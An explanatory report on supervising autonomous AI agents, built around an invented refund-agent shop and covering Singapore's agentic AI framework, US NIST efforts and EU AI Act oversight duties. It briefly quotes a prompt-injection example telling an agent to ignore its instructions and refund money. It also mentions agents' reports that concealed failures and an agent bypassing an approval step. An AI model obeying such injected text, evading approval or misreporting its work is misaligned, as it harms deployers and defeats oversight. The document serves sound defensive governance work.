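# Operating standards and human supervision for autonomous AI agents

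## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a payment system. It acts by itself, whereas a chatbot only produces an answer for a person to act on. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent handling an employee's travel expenses. The agent transcribes the receipts, sorts them into categories and submits them. If the employer's system flags a hotel bill, the agent may ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs something from a person.

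Companies, hospitals and AI laboratories now run agents on live systems, where a mistake can move money or erase records. The organisation that uses an agent is the deployer, and the one that built the model is the developer. A laboratory that uses its own agents is both. A model's operating practice is everything people set up around it: permissions, instructions, procedures, monitoring, review and the response to problems. Written standards for operating practice now include a national framework in Singapore and the European Union's AI Act.

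### One refund, from request to receipt

A hypothetical online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. Its setup follows OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for companies that draws many of its examples from customer service. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived cracked.

The model reads and produces text, and cannot refund anything on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and determines which of its actions take effect. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, tools, context management and guardrails among its parts. In the shop, the harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund and handing the case to a member of staff. The model first requests an order lookup, and the harness runs it and returns the result.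 The model then requests a refund of £60. The harness checks that request against its rules and calls the payment system, and the model writes to the customer.

The shop's prompt might tell the agent to refund up to £100 for damaged goods and pass anything larger to a person. Permission is what the agent's accounts and credentials technically allow it to do, whatever the prompt says. If the shop has given the agent the finance manager's login, the agent has permission to refund £10,000, and only the prompt tells it not to. The model may misapply that instruction, or a customer may try to override it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. A credential with a £100 limit would block that payment however the model handled the message. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu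 and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, recommends representing authority outside natural language, as named resources, permitted operations and limits on value and time that a machine can enforce.

Before launch, the shop can test the refund agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. The sandbox would hold copied orders and a payment system that moves no money. Such a test, which measures what a model can do or how it behaves, is called an evaluation, and developers often run one before releasing a model. In live use, the agent cannot stay wholly inside a sandbox because its job is to pay real people.

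While the agent works, the harness should log every message, tool request, result and approval. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for this log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures. If the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, the evidence that it was sent is the payment system's receipt.

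### Where people can act

People can intervene in the shop's refunds at six points. The times below are rough guesses for the invented shop, meant to show which points take the most time.

| Point | What the person sees | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The goal, instructions and permissions, but no actual case | Hours or days before launch, and more whenever the policy changes |
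| Approving a step | One proposed action and whatever context the harness displays | About two minutes of staff time each; the customer waits until someone answers |
| Watching | A stream of actions, or only the alerts | Attention for as long as the agent runs |
| Sampling finished work | Whole cases with their outcomes | A few minutes per case, for as many cases as the shop chooses |
| Stopping the agent | A sign of trouble, often without its cause | Seconds, if the right person is present; then lost service until the restart |
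| Investigating afterwards | The log, the receipts and the damage | Hours to weeks |

None of these people can replace all the others. Zhu and Cai observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works for a support agent that cancels orders. When the model requests a cancellation, the harness records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, then saves the state of the run. Once a person approves or rejects the request, possibly much later, the same run resumes from the saved state. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the pending action,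 so the agent could still arrange to collect broken goods while a £400 refund awaits approval.

Staff time is harder to save. If the shop receives 500 refund requests a day and each approval takes two minutes, approving them all takes almost seventeen hours, enough work for two full-time clerks. The quality of the approvals is also likely to fall. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. Its programming agent, Claude Code, therefore has a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before the work begins. The user makes fewer decisions this way, but makes them longer before the agent acts. *Stop Hand-Holding Your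 Coding Agent*, a 2026 study of the loops in which agents run, cites research showing that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Few people can follow everything an agent does for long, so deployers add a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Someone must then act on the flag. Escalation means passing the warning to someone with the authority to pause or stop the agent, and containment means stopping the harmful activity and limiting its spread. In the shop, containment would mean revoking the agent's payment credential and cancelling any refunds the bank has not yet processed. A night-shift worker who sees the alert but isn't authorized to revoke the credential can only call someone who is.

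Watching is also difficult because the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator retains for when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that current designs degrade the oversight they rely on. Theirs is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns older kinds of automation, so it provides good support for the effect's existence but weaker support for how large it is among people who supervise agents.

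### Why reversibility matters more than frequency

A shop can't approve every action an agent takes, so it has to choose which ones need approval. Approval is most useful for actions whose damage can't be repaired later, because it is the only point at which a person sees a specific action and can still prevent it. People set the task before any particular case exists. Sampling and investigation come after the action, and watching and stopping usually do too. It is therefore usually a mistake to choose the actions the agent performs most often, even though most of the errors may occur there.

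Suppose the agent files one return in fifty under the wrong category, and once a year emails one customer's address and order history to another. The filing errors happen ten times a day, but a clerk who samples the week's work will notice the pattern and correct the records in an afternoon. Nobody can take back the email. A rule based on frequency would require approval for each filing, which would take up attention and achieve little.

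Published guidance mostly agrees on which actions need human approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always warrant approval, whereas reading files and searching the web generally do not. It also considers the action's scope, cost and novelty, and the agent's confidence about what the user wants. OpenAI's guide proposes rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it has write access, its reversibility, the account permissions it needs and its financial impact. It lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. Some builders already work this way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* found human approval in 36 percent of the agent loops it examined, concentrated on destructive, financial and external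 actions and those that affect live systems.

Reading can still do harm, since an agent that has read confidential records may disclose them in its next message. Whether an action is reversible also depends partly on the deployer. Deleting a database is reversible only if the company keeps a backup that the agent cannot reach, so a deployer can sometimes make an approval unnecessary by making the action easier to undo.

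How often an agent acts also matters, because small actions add up. Forty refunds of £50 each pass under a £100 limit but together cost as much as one refund of £2,000. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military agents, addresses this with an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as a read-only database query) to 1 (impossible to undo). When the total reaches a set limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it again. The shop's equivalent would be a daily ceiling on refunds. Once the agent reached it, a manager would review the day's cases and decide whether to allow more.

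### Scale, capability and reliability

Whether a better model would need less of this supervision depends on whether "better" means greater scale, capability or reliability. Scale is the size of the model and the amount of computation used to train it. Capability is how hard a task the model can complete. Reliability is how consistently an agent does a task correctly and within its limits when the task is repeated or slightly changed.

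Larger models have generally been more capable, but capability can grow for other reasons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance with the research itself. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

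The best-known measure of an AI agent's capability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR stresses that this measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that someone can leave the agent alone for two hours. An agent with a 50 percent success rate across tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A deployer can plan around the tasks on which an agent always fails, but the mixed ones are riskier because a successful trial does not guarantee that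 the next run will succeed.

By late 2026, some tests could no longer reliably measure what AI models could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Anthropic reports that in one project Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

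Most of these achievements are in software and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Abilities elsewhere are uneven. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put time horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Models have advanced since then, but the gap is relevant to a shop whose agent must click through an old accounts program. A refund is a simple task, though, so the shop needs to know whether the agent is reliable enough to get it right for the five-hundredth customer of the day and to keep to the limit when a customer pleads.

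### Two comparisons

Suppose the shop's agent sends £5,000 to a fraudster. The finance manager blames the model for acting on the fraudster's story. The model's developer replies that nobody should have given the agent a payment credential with no spending limit. Their disagreement raises the general question of how much of the outcome comes from the model and how much from the way people run it.

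Zhu and Cai treat the system under study as a configuration, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it operates and U the user or institution that delegates authority. To see the effect of operating practice, we can keep M fixed and change the practice around it. If the same model loses money when its credential has broad permissions and nobody reviews its work, but loses none with narrow permissions and good review, the practice made the difference. To see the effect of the model, we can keep the practice fixed and change M. If one model pays a fraudster and another refuses under identical instructions, permissions and supervision, the difference lies in the models.

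Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a system for programming tasks, as evidence that the commands and feedback a harness gives a model can materially affect its performance, even when the model stays the same. This evidence concerns success at the task and does little to show whether an agent keeps within its limits. It also varies only the harness, which is a small part of operating practice. A fair test of operating practice as a whole would have to meet something like the reporting standard that Zhu and Cai propose. Under that standard, researchers would identify the exact model, harness and credentials, run repeated trials, record how often people intervened and how severe the failures were, and count actions that complied with policy separately from those that were merely completed.

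Incidents seldom come close to this. Typically one model fails under one operating practice, often in a single run, and nobody repeats the week with a different model or a lower ceiling. Afterwards the company may lower the ceiling, rewrite the instructions and move to a newer model in the same month, so if the trouble stops, it cannot tell which change was responsible. The public hears about failures but not about uneventful runs, so it has no way to calculate a failure rate. Even investigators with unusual access may be unable to publish what they learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

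Investigators can still settle some points from how an incident happened. They can establish without an experiment that if the credential had been limited to paying out £100, no model could have used it to send £5,000 in one payment. The claim that a more capable model would have refused the fraudster is harder to support, because measuring how often a model would refuse takes repeated trials under the same conditions. Explanations that point to operating practice therefore have an advantage in any account of an incident, partly because they are the ones the available evidence can confirm.

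## What Singapore's framework asks of organisations that deploy agents

On 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, announced guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) calls them the world's first comprehensive guide of this kind for enterprises. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that wrote the guidelines, revised them after hearing from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

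Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers companies that build their own agents and those that buy them. IMDA groups its recommendations into four areas: advance limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls, and end-user responsibilities.

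### Limits set before launch

A deployer first decides whether a task suits an agent. IMDA assesses risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would cause. The harm depends on factors such as how sensitive the agent's data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and how easily someone could reverse its actions. Failure becomes more likely when the task is more complex, the agent has more freedom to choose its own steps, or it meets more untrusted material from outside. For some tasks, ordinary software that follows fixed rules will be the better choice.

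Dayos, an automation company, supplied one of the framework's case studies. Before an agent took over its internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs. The case study gives no error rate for the agent.

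Dayos scores access requests as fully reversible and puts them in its lowest tier, where the user confirms or rejects what the agent proposes. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the employee will still know what they read in any confidential files they opened. The employee who asked for access also has little reason to object to getting too much of it. Dayos puts "permission modifications" in its highest tier, so a request's tier depends on which of the two labels it receives.

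Once a task has passed this assessment, IMDA recommends giving the agent only the tools and data it needs, having it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline. It generally advises deployers to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits, and bound by design". A deterministic limit gives the same result every time, like the £100 cap on the refund agent's credential. If a deployer has to rely on the prompt, IMDA suggests adding monitoring or human review.

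Each agent should also have its own identity, which the organisation issues from a central system and ties to a responsible person or department. If the agent uses the finance manager's login, the refunds it issues will be logged under the finance manager's name. Permissions should expire, and the agent should be unable to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

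Terminal 3, a data privacy company, applies much of this to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it does not allow. However, IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

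### Accountability and approval

The organisation then has to decide who is responsible for what. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders define the permitted uses and the escalation process, while product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set the baseline protections and try to break them. Users follow the policy and report faults. If the agent comes from a supplier, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. If the supplier can't provide basic features such as a log of tool calls, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent a narrower task.

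IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in health care or law, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and wherever users have set their own limits. The request for approval should be short and state the risk, because a reviewer is unlikely to find the problem in pages of raw logs. For a high-risk action, the organisation can also require the reviewer to write down a reason.

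Organisations also need to check their reviewers, and version 1.5 adds two measures for this: how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without reading them. Both measures are ambiguous, however. A reviewer who rejects 1 percent of proposals may be inattentive, or the agent may be wrong only 1 percent of the time. An organisation could tell these apart by occasionally inserting proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how often reviewers catch them.

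IMDA recommends denying an action by default when nobody is available to approve it or no policy covers it. This protects the organisation if someone misses a warning, but it can delay work, so the number of approval requests matters more. GovTech, Singapore's digital services agency, reduced the burden on its developers by letting coding agents run some commands in sandboxes without approval. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, varies how long an approval lasts. Permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, so the safety of a permanent approval depends on how well it recognises suspicious commands.

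### Controls, tests and later changes

IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by paying a valid refund without the approval it needed. The tests should show whether the agent completes the task, follows procedure, calls the right tools in the right order and handles errors. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, testers should repeat each test and make small changes to the input.

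Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one trial, an agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. According to its recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. A test that checked only whether the agent had filled in the form would have missed the unneeded details. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the testers' diagnosis is best treated as a hypothesis to check.

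Tests can also check whether an agent reveals information to users who aren't entitled to see it. Knovel, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments with seven user accounts across four business areas. Knovel logged in as a user with restricted access and asked progressively more indirect questions about areas that were off limits to that user. To detect leaks, it compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

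Since testing can't anticipate everything, IMDA recommends a gradual rollout. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tool servers. It built central logging during that phase, and plans to extend the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. The deployer should also decide in advance what each type of alert will trigger after launch. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until someone has looked at it.

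IMDA also recommends reviewing an agent when its model, tools or performance change, or when the business around it or the law does. The depth of the review depends on the risk, so a new model may require a full review while "prompt refinements" may get a lighter one. But in many deployments the prompt contains the refund policy, and rewording one sentence could alter thousands of decisions. IMDA warns that small modifications to a complex system can have large effects, so a deployer would do better to classify a prompt change by what it could affect rather than by the number of words changed.

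### What users need to know

For customers and other outsiders who deal with an organisation's agent, IMDA puts most weight on transparency. The organisation should tell them at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it fails. Workday, a business software company, gives users of its recruitment agent a factsheet that also lists what the agent can't do, such as make hiring decisions.

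Employees who work with agents also need training in the common ways agents fail, and a route for reporting errors. IMDA also wants them to keep practising the underlying job. If agents take over the entry-level work that new staff used to learn from, an organisation may find during an outage that nobody remembers how to do it by hand. Training staff only to use the agent won't prevent this loss of skill, which is close to the irony of automation that Bainbridge described.

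### Autonomy that an agent earns

IMDA says little about how good performance might reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address this question in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including academics, government specialists and AI company staff.

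The companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege, traceable identity and auditability belong mainly to the design stage. Validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability concern testing and release. Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight apply to agents already in operation. Most of these have a counterpart in IMDA's framework, but some go further. Runtime assurance means checking that an agent still behaves as it did when the organisation approved it, because its stored memory can change its behaviour over time. Interruptibility includes reversing an agent's actions as well as stopping it, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls.

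Because people can't approve every action in a long task, Principle 10, on human oversight, calls for human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". Sensitivity is a separate test because an agent can do harm just by reading confidential records. The organisation can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues ask developers to base any relaxation on performance data, and deployers to choose a mix of approval, monitoring and batch review that suits their work.

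Companies have practical reasons to want this. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a central weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. Amazon's cloud division proposes reducing autonomy automatically when the system detects a security event, so that autonomy could fall as well as rise.

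The evidence behind the ten principles comes largely from companies' own documentation, government guidance and research papers. A control that several companies have adopted is probably practical, but its adoption doesn't show how much harm it prevents. The agreement between the two Singapore documents isn't independent confirmation, because IMDA staff helped organise and write the Consensus, and the companion report cites IMDA's framework throughout. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and leave out agents that work as their developers built them but still pursue the wrong goals.

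### A refund agent under the framework

The online shop introduced earlier, which receives 500 refund requests a day, can use both documents to plan its agent. The shop's choices in the table are invented, and most of the numbers in the last column have no equivalent in the framework.

| Element | What IMDA recommends | What the shop decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A unique identity with the minimum access | Look up one order at a time and refund only the card that paid |
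| Spending limit | A limit that the system enforces | £100 per refund and £20,000 a day |
| Approval points | High-stakes, irreversible, unusual and user-defined cases | Refunds over £100, and any customer's third claim in a month |
| Log | A complete record that nobody can delete | Every lookup, request, approval and payment receipt, for two years |
| Stop mechanism | A procedure for taking the agent offline | A switch in the payment system that cancels the agent's credential |
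| Escalation contact | A person whom users can reach | The duty manager, with a deputy at night; both may use the switch |
| Review date | Regular audits, and a review after significant changes | After 30 days, then quarterly, and before any change of model or refund policy |

The approval points are the hardest to settle. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every refund and every reply to a customer, which would bring back the seventeen hours of daily work the shop was trying to avoid. But elsewhere in the framework, IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only for payments "above a predefined amount", and the shop follows this version. If 25 refunds a day exceed £100 and another ten come from customers on their third claim, approving them at two minutes each takes 70 minutes.

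Suppose a customer asks at two in the morning for a £240 refund on a broken coffee machine. The payment system requires approval for the refund, and the clerk has gone home. Payment is blocked by default until someone approves it, so the agent tells the customer that a person will decide in the morning. The clerk then sees the order, the photograph, the amount and any earlier claims on one screen, and approves or rejects the refund. If a hundred such requests arrived in the same hour, an alert would go to the deputy, who is authorised to cancel the agent's credential without contacting anyone else.

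The stop switch sits in the payment system so it still works if the agent malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues report that IMDA recommends this kind of separation in its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The shop also needs a list of refunds the bank hasn't yet processed, so the duty manager knows which to cancel.

Two agents can also conflict even when each works correctly. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain threshold. A customer could then be promised a refund that the shop doesn't pay. The shop can prevent this by running the fraud check before the refund and letting the support agent announce a payment only after the receipt arrives.

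After a good first month, the manager may want to raise the £100 limit to £150. Principle 10 allows this if the agent has shown it is reliable, but gives no figure for how much evidence is enough. If 1 percent of the agent's refunds were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time. A clean sample of that size is good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, provided the clerks who check it notice every mistake. Checking 300 cases at three minutes each takes about fifteen hours. In a shop with 500 requests a day, however, an error rate just under 1 percent could mean almost five wrong refunds daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean cases and 150 hours.

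The sample also has to come from refunds that the higher limit would newly cover. Success with £30 refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle £140 refunds, which are more attractive to fraudsters. The shop can get better evidence from the approval queue by comparing the agent's proposals for refunds between £100 and £150 with the clerks' decisions. If ten such cases arrive each day, the shop will have 300 in a month. A change of model would make much of this record irrelevant, and the shop should then restore the old limit until it has built a new record. Few deployers have published a schedule of this kind, though Utah's pilot of AI prescribing, a later case, has one.

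### How much the framework leaves open

Most of the framework's recommendations begin with "organisations should consider" or "can include". IMDA doesn't specify how low an override rate has to fall before it becomes a concern, how many finished cases to audit, or what amount makes a payment high-stakes. A shop that required approval only above £10,000 would have as good a claim to be following the framework as the shop in the table. An outsider would need to see both shops' numbers to tell which supervised its agent well.

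The case studies don't fill this gap. They show that companies from several industries found the advice workable, and their detail makes them the most useful part of the document for someone designing a deployment. But they describe how deployments were set up and seldom report errors, incidents or money lost. Organisations also have little incentive to submit case studies of failed deployments.

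Deployers also depend on information that developers often don't publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the sample covers well-known products rather than agents in general. Still, IMDA tells deployers to request disclosures from their suppliers, and these counts suggest that a small shop will often have to obtain them by contract or do its own testing.

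There is a reasonable case for leaving the thresholds open. A £100 limit that suits a kettle shop would make a jeweller's agent useless and be far too high for a shop that sells phone cases. Agents are also changing quickly. IMDA added override rates, change reviews and new risk factors within four months, which would be difficult with a statute. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI* attributes the approach to Singapore's wish for guardrails that still leave room for innovation.

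This argument supports letting deployers choose their own numbers, but not letting them go without any. IMDA could keep the framework voluntary and flexible while asking every deployer to write down its approval threshold, audit sample, escalation contact and next review date, with reasons for each. The shop's table fits on half a page. Without such a record, a later investigator can't establish whether the shop broke its own rules or never had any, and nobody can tell whether one of the "regular" audits that IMDA recommends is overdue. The European Union has binding oversight duties, but only for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk.

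### What the United States has published

The United States began with technical standards. On 17 February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, launched a programme to make agents secure and able to work with one another. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols that a community develops and maintains, and research into agent security and identity. NIST aims mainly at the shared technology that many companies' agents will depend on, whereas IMDA advises a company on how to run an agent.

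NIST first asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, which according to the law firm Pillsbury would cover financial services, health care and education. Two blog posts on identity followed. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. IMDA concedes that its own advice on agent identity is provisional, so a workable American standard could eventually give Singapore's deployers something they lack.

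Two other documents from the autumn are relevant to agents, though neither is labelled as a product of the initiative or is a finished technical standard for agents. In October, NIST joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. By then NIST had adopted the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI and renamed its AI centre accordingly. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

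NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the most concrete of these publications. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. If the refund agent found a way around the approval step by itself, that could qualify. If a fraudster tricked the agent into making a payment, that would not count, because an adversary directed the action.

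The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include securing the monitors themselves, and verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume. IMDA recommends monitoring, failsafe mechanisms and a named person to contact, but its advice deals mostly with what happens inside the organisation. The American agencies add coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident. For the shop, this would mean telling the customers whose refunds went astray, which its table doesn't yet include.

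## What European law requires of human overseers

Most of the European Union's oversight duties would not apply to the shop's refund agent, even if all its customers lived in the EU. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes those duties only on high-risk systems, and handling refunds is not on its list of high-risk uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that a customer service agent mainly has to comply with a transparency rule and data protection law, unless its output is used in credit or insurance decisions. Screening job applicants is on the high-risk list, even if the agent doing it runs on the same model as the refund agent.

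The EU AI Act does not define "agent". It regulates "AI systems", a term broad enough to include nearly all agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents therefore fall under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It is also high-risk if its provider (the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name) intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

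Annex III systems that perform only minor tasks can be exempt from the high-risk classification. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a system that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications is exempt, since neither task affects who gets the job. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's classification, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Systems that profile people can't be exempt either. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers who judge their systems not to be high-risk must still register them in an EU database.

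Classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well for a product sold to rank CVs. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because the same agent may book flights and shortlist job applicants, and the provider may have mentioned neither use.

The European Commission's draft proposes that if a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. For example, excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales demonstration shows the agent shortlisting job candidates.

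Taken literally, this makes almost every capable general-purpose agent high-risk until its provider excludes the listed uses wherever it describes the product, so providers have an obvious reason to exclude them. An employer that screens applicants with the agent anyway may then have changed its intended purpose, in which case the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. A recruiter could trigger this by pasting forty CVs into a general assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps in information between model providers, system providers and deployers. Here the heaviest duties would pass to an employer that cannot inspect the model. It is unclear how far courts would take this, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

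### The duties in one hiring round

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent and receives 1,200 applications for twelve engineering posts. The agent acknowledges each application, copies the CV details into a database and scores the candidate against the job description. It then invites the 60 highest-scoring candidates to interview and emails a rejection to the other 1,140. The agent didn't recognise one rejected applicant's engineering degree from Manila and recorded it as missing.

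| Step | Status if the agent did nothing else | What a person should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the application | Exempt | Very little, since nothing depends on it |
| Copy CV details into a database | Exempt | Compare the entry with the CV |
| Score and rank candidates | High-risk | See the reasons for a score and disregard it |
| Reject a candidate | High-risk | Understand the grounds and reverse the rejection while posts are open |
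| Schedule interviews | Exempt | Correct a wrong time |

The last column applies the Act's general duties to this invented case. Some of the exemptions in the middle column no longer apply when one agent does everything, because the Commission's draft assesses linked components as a single system and expressly includes agentic systems. Copying CV details is exempt by itself, but here the copied details determine the scores, so this step, where the Manila graduate's problem began, belongs to the high-risk system.

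People can discover that the agent lost the degree only if there is a record of it. Under the logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for recruitment. If a provider logged only the final scores, the logs would not show that the degree was lost. They would arguably fall short of the traceability the Act requires, but the provider makes that judgement first.

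Article 14 deals with human oversight. It obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
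- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A screen that shows only "score 41, reject" lets a recruiter override the result but gives no basis for doing so. To catch the mistake, the recruiter needs to see the requirement the applicant supposedly failed next to the CV that lists the degree.

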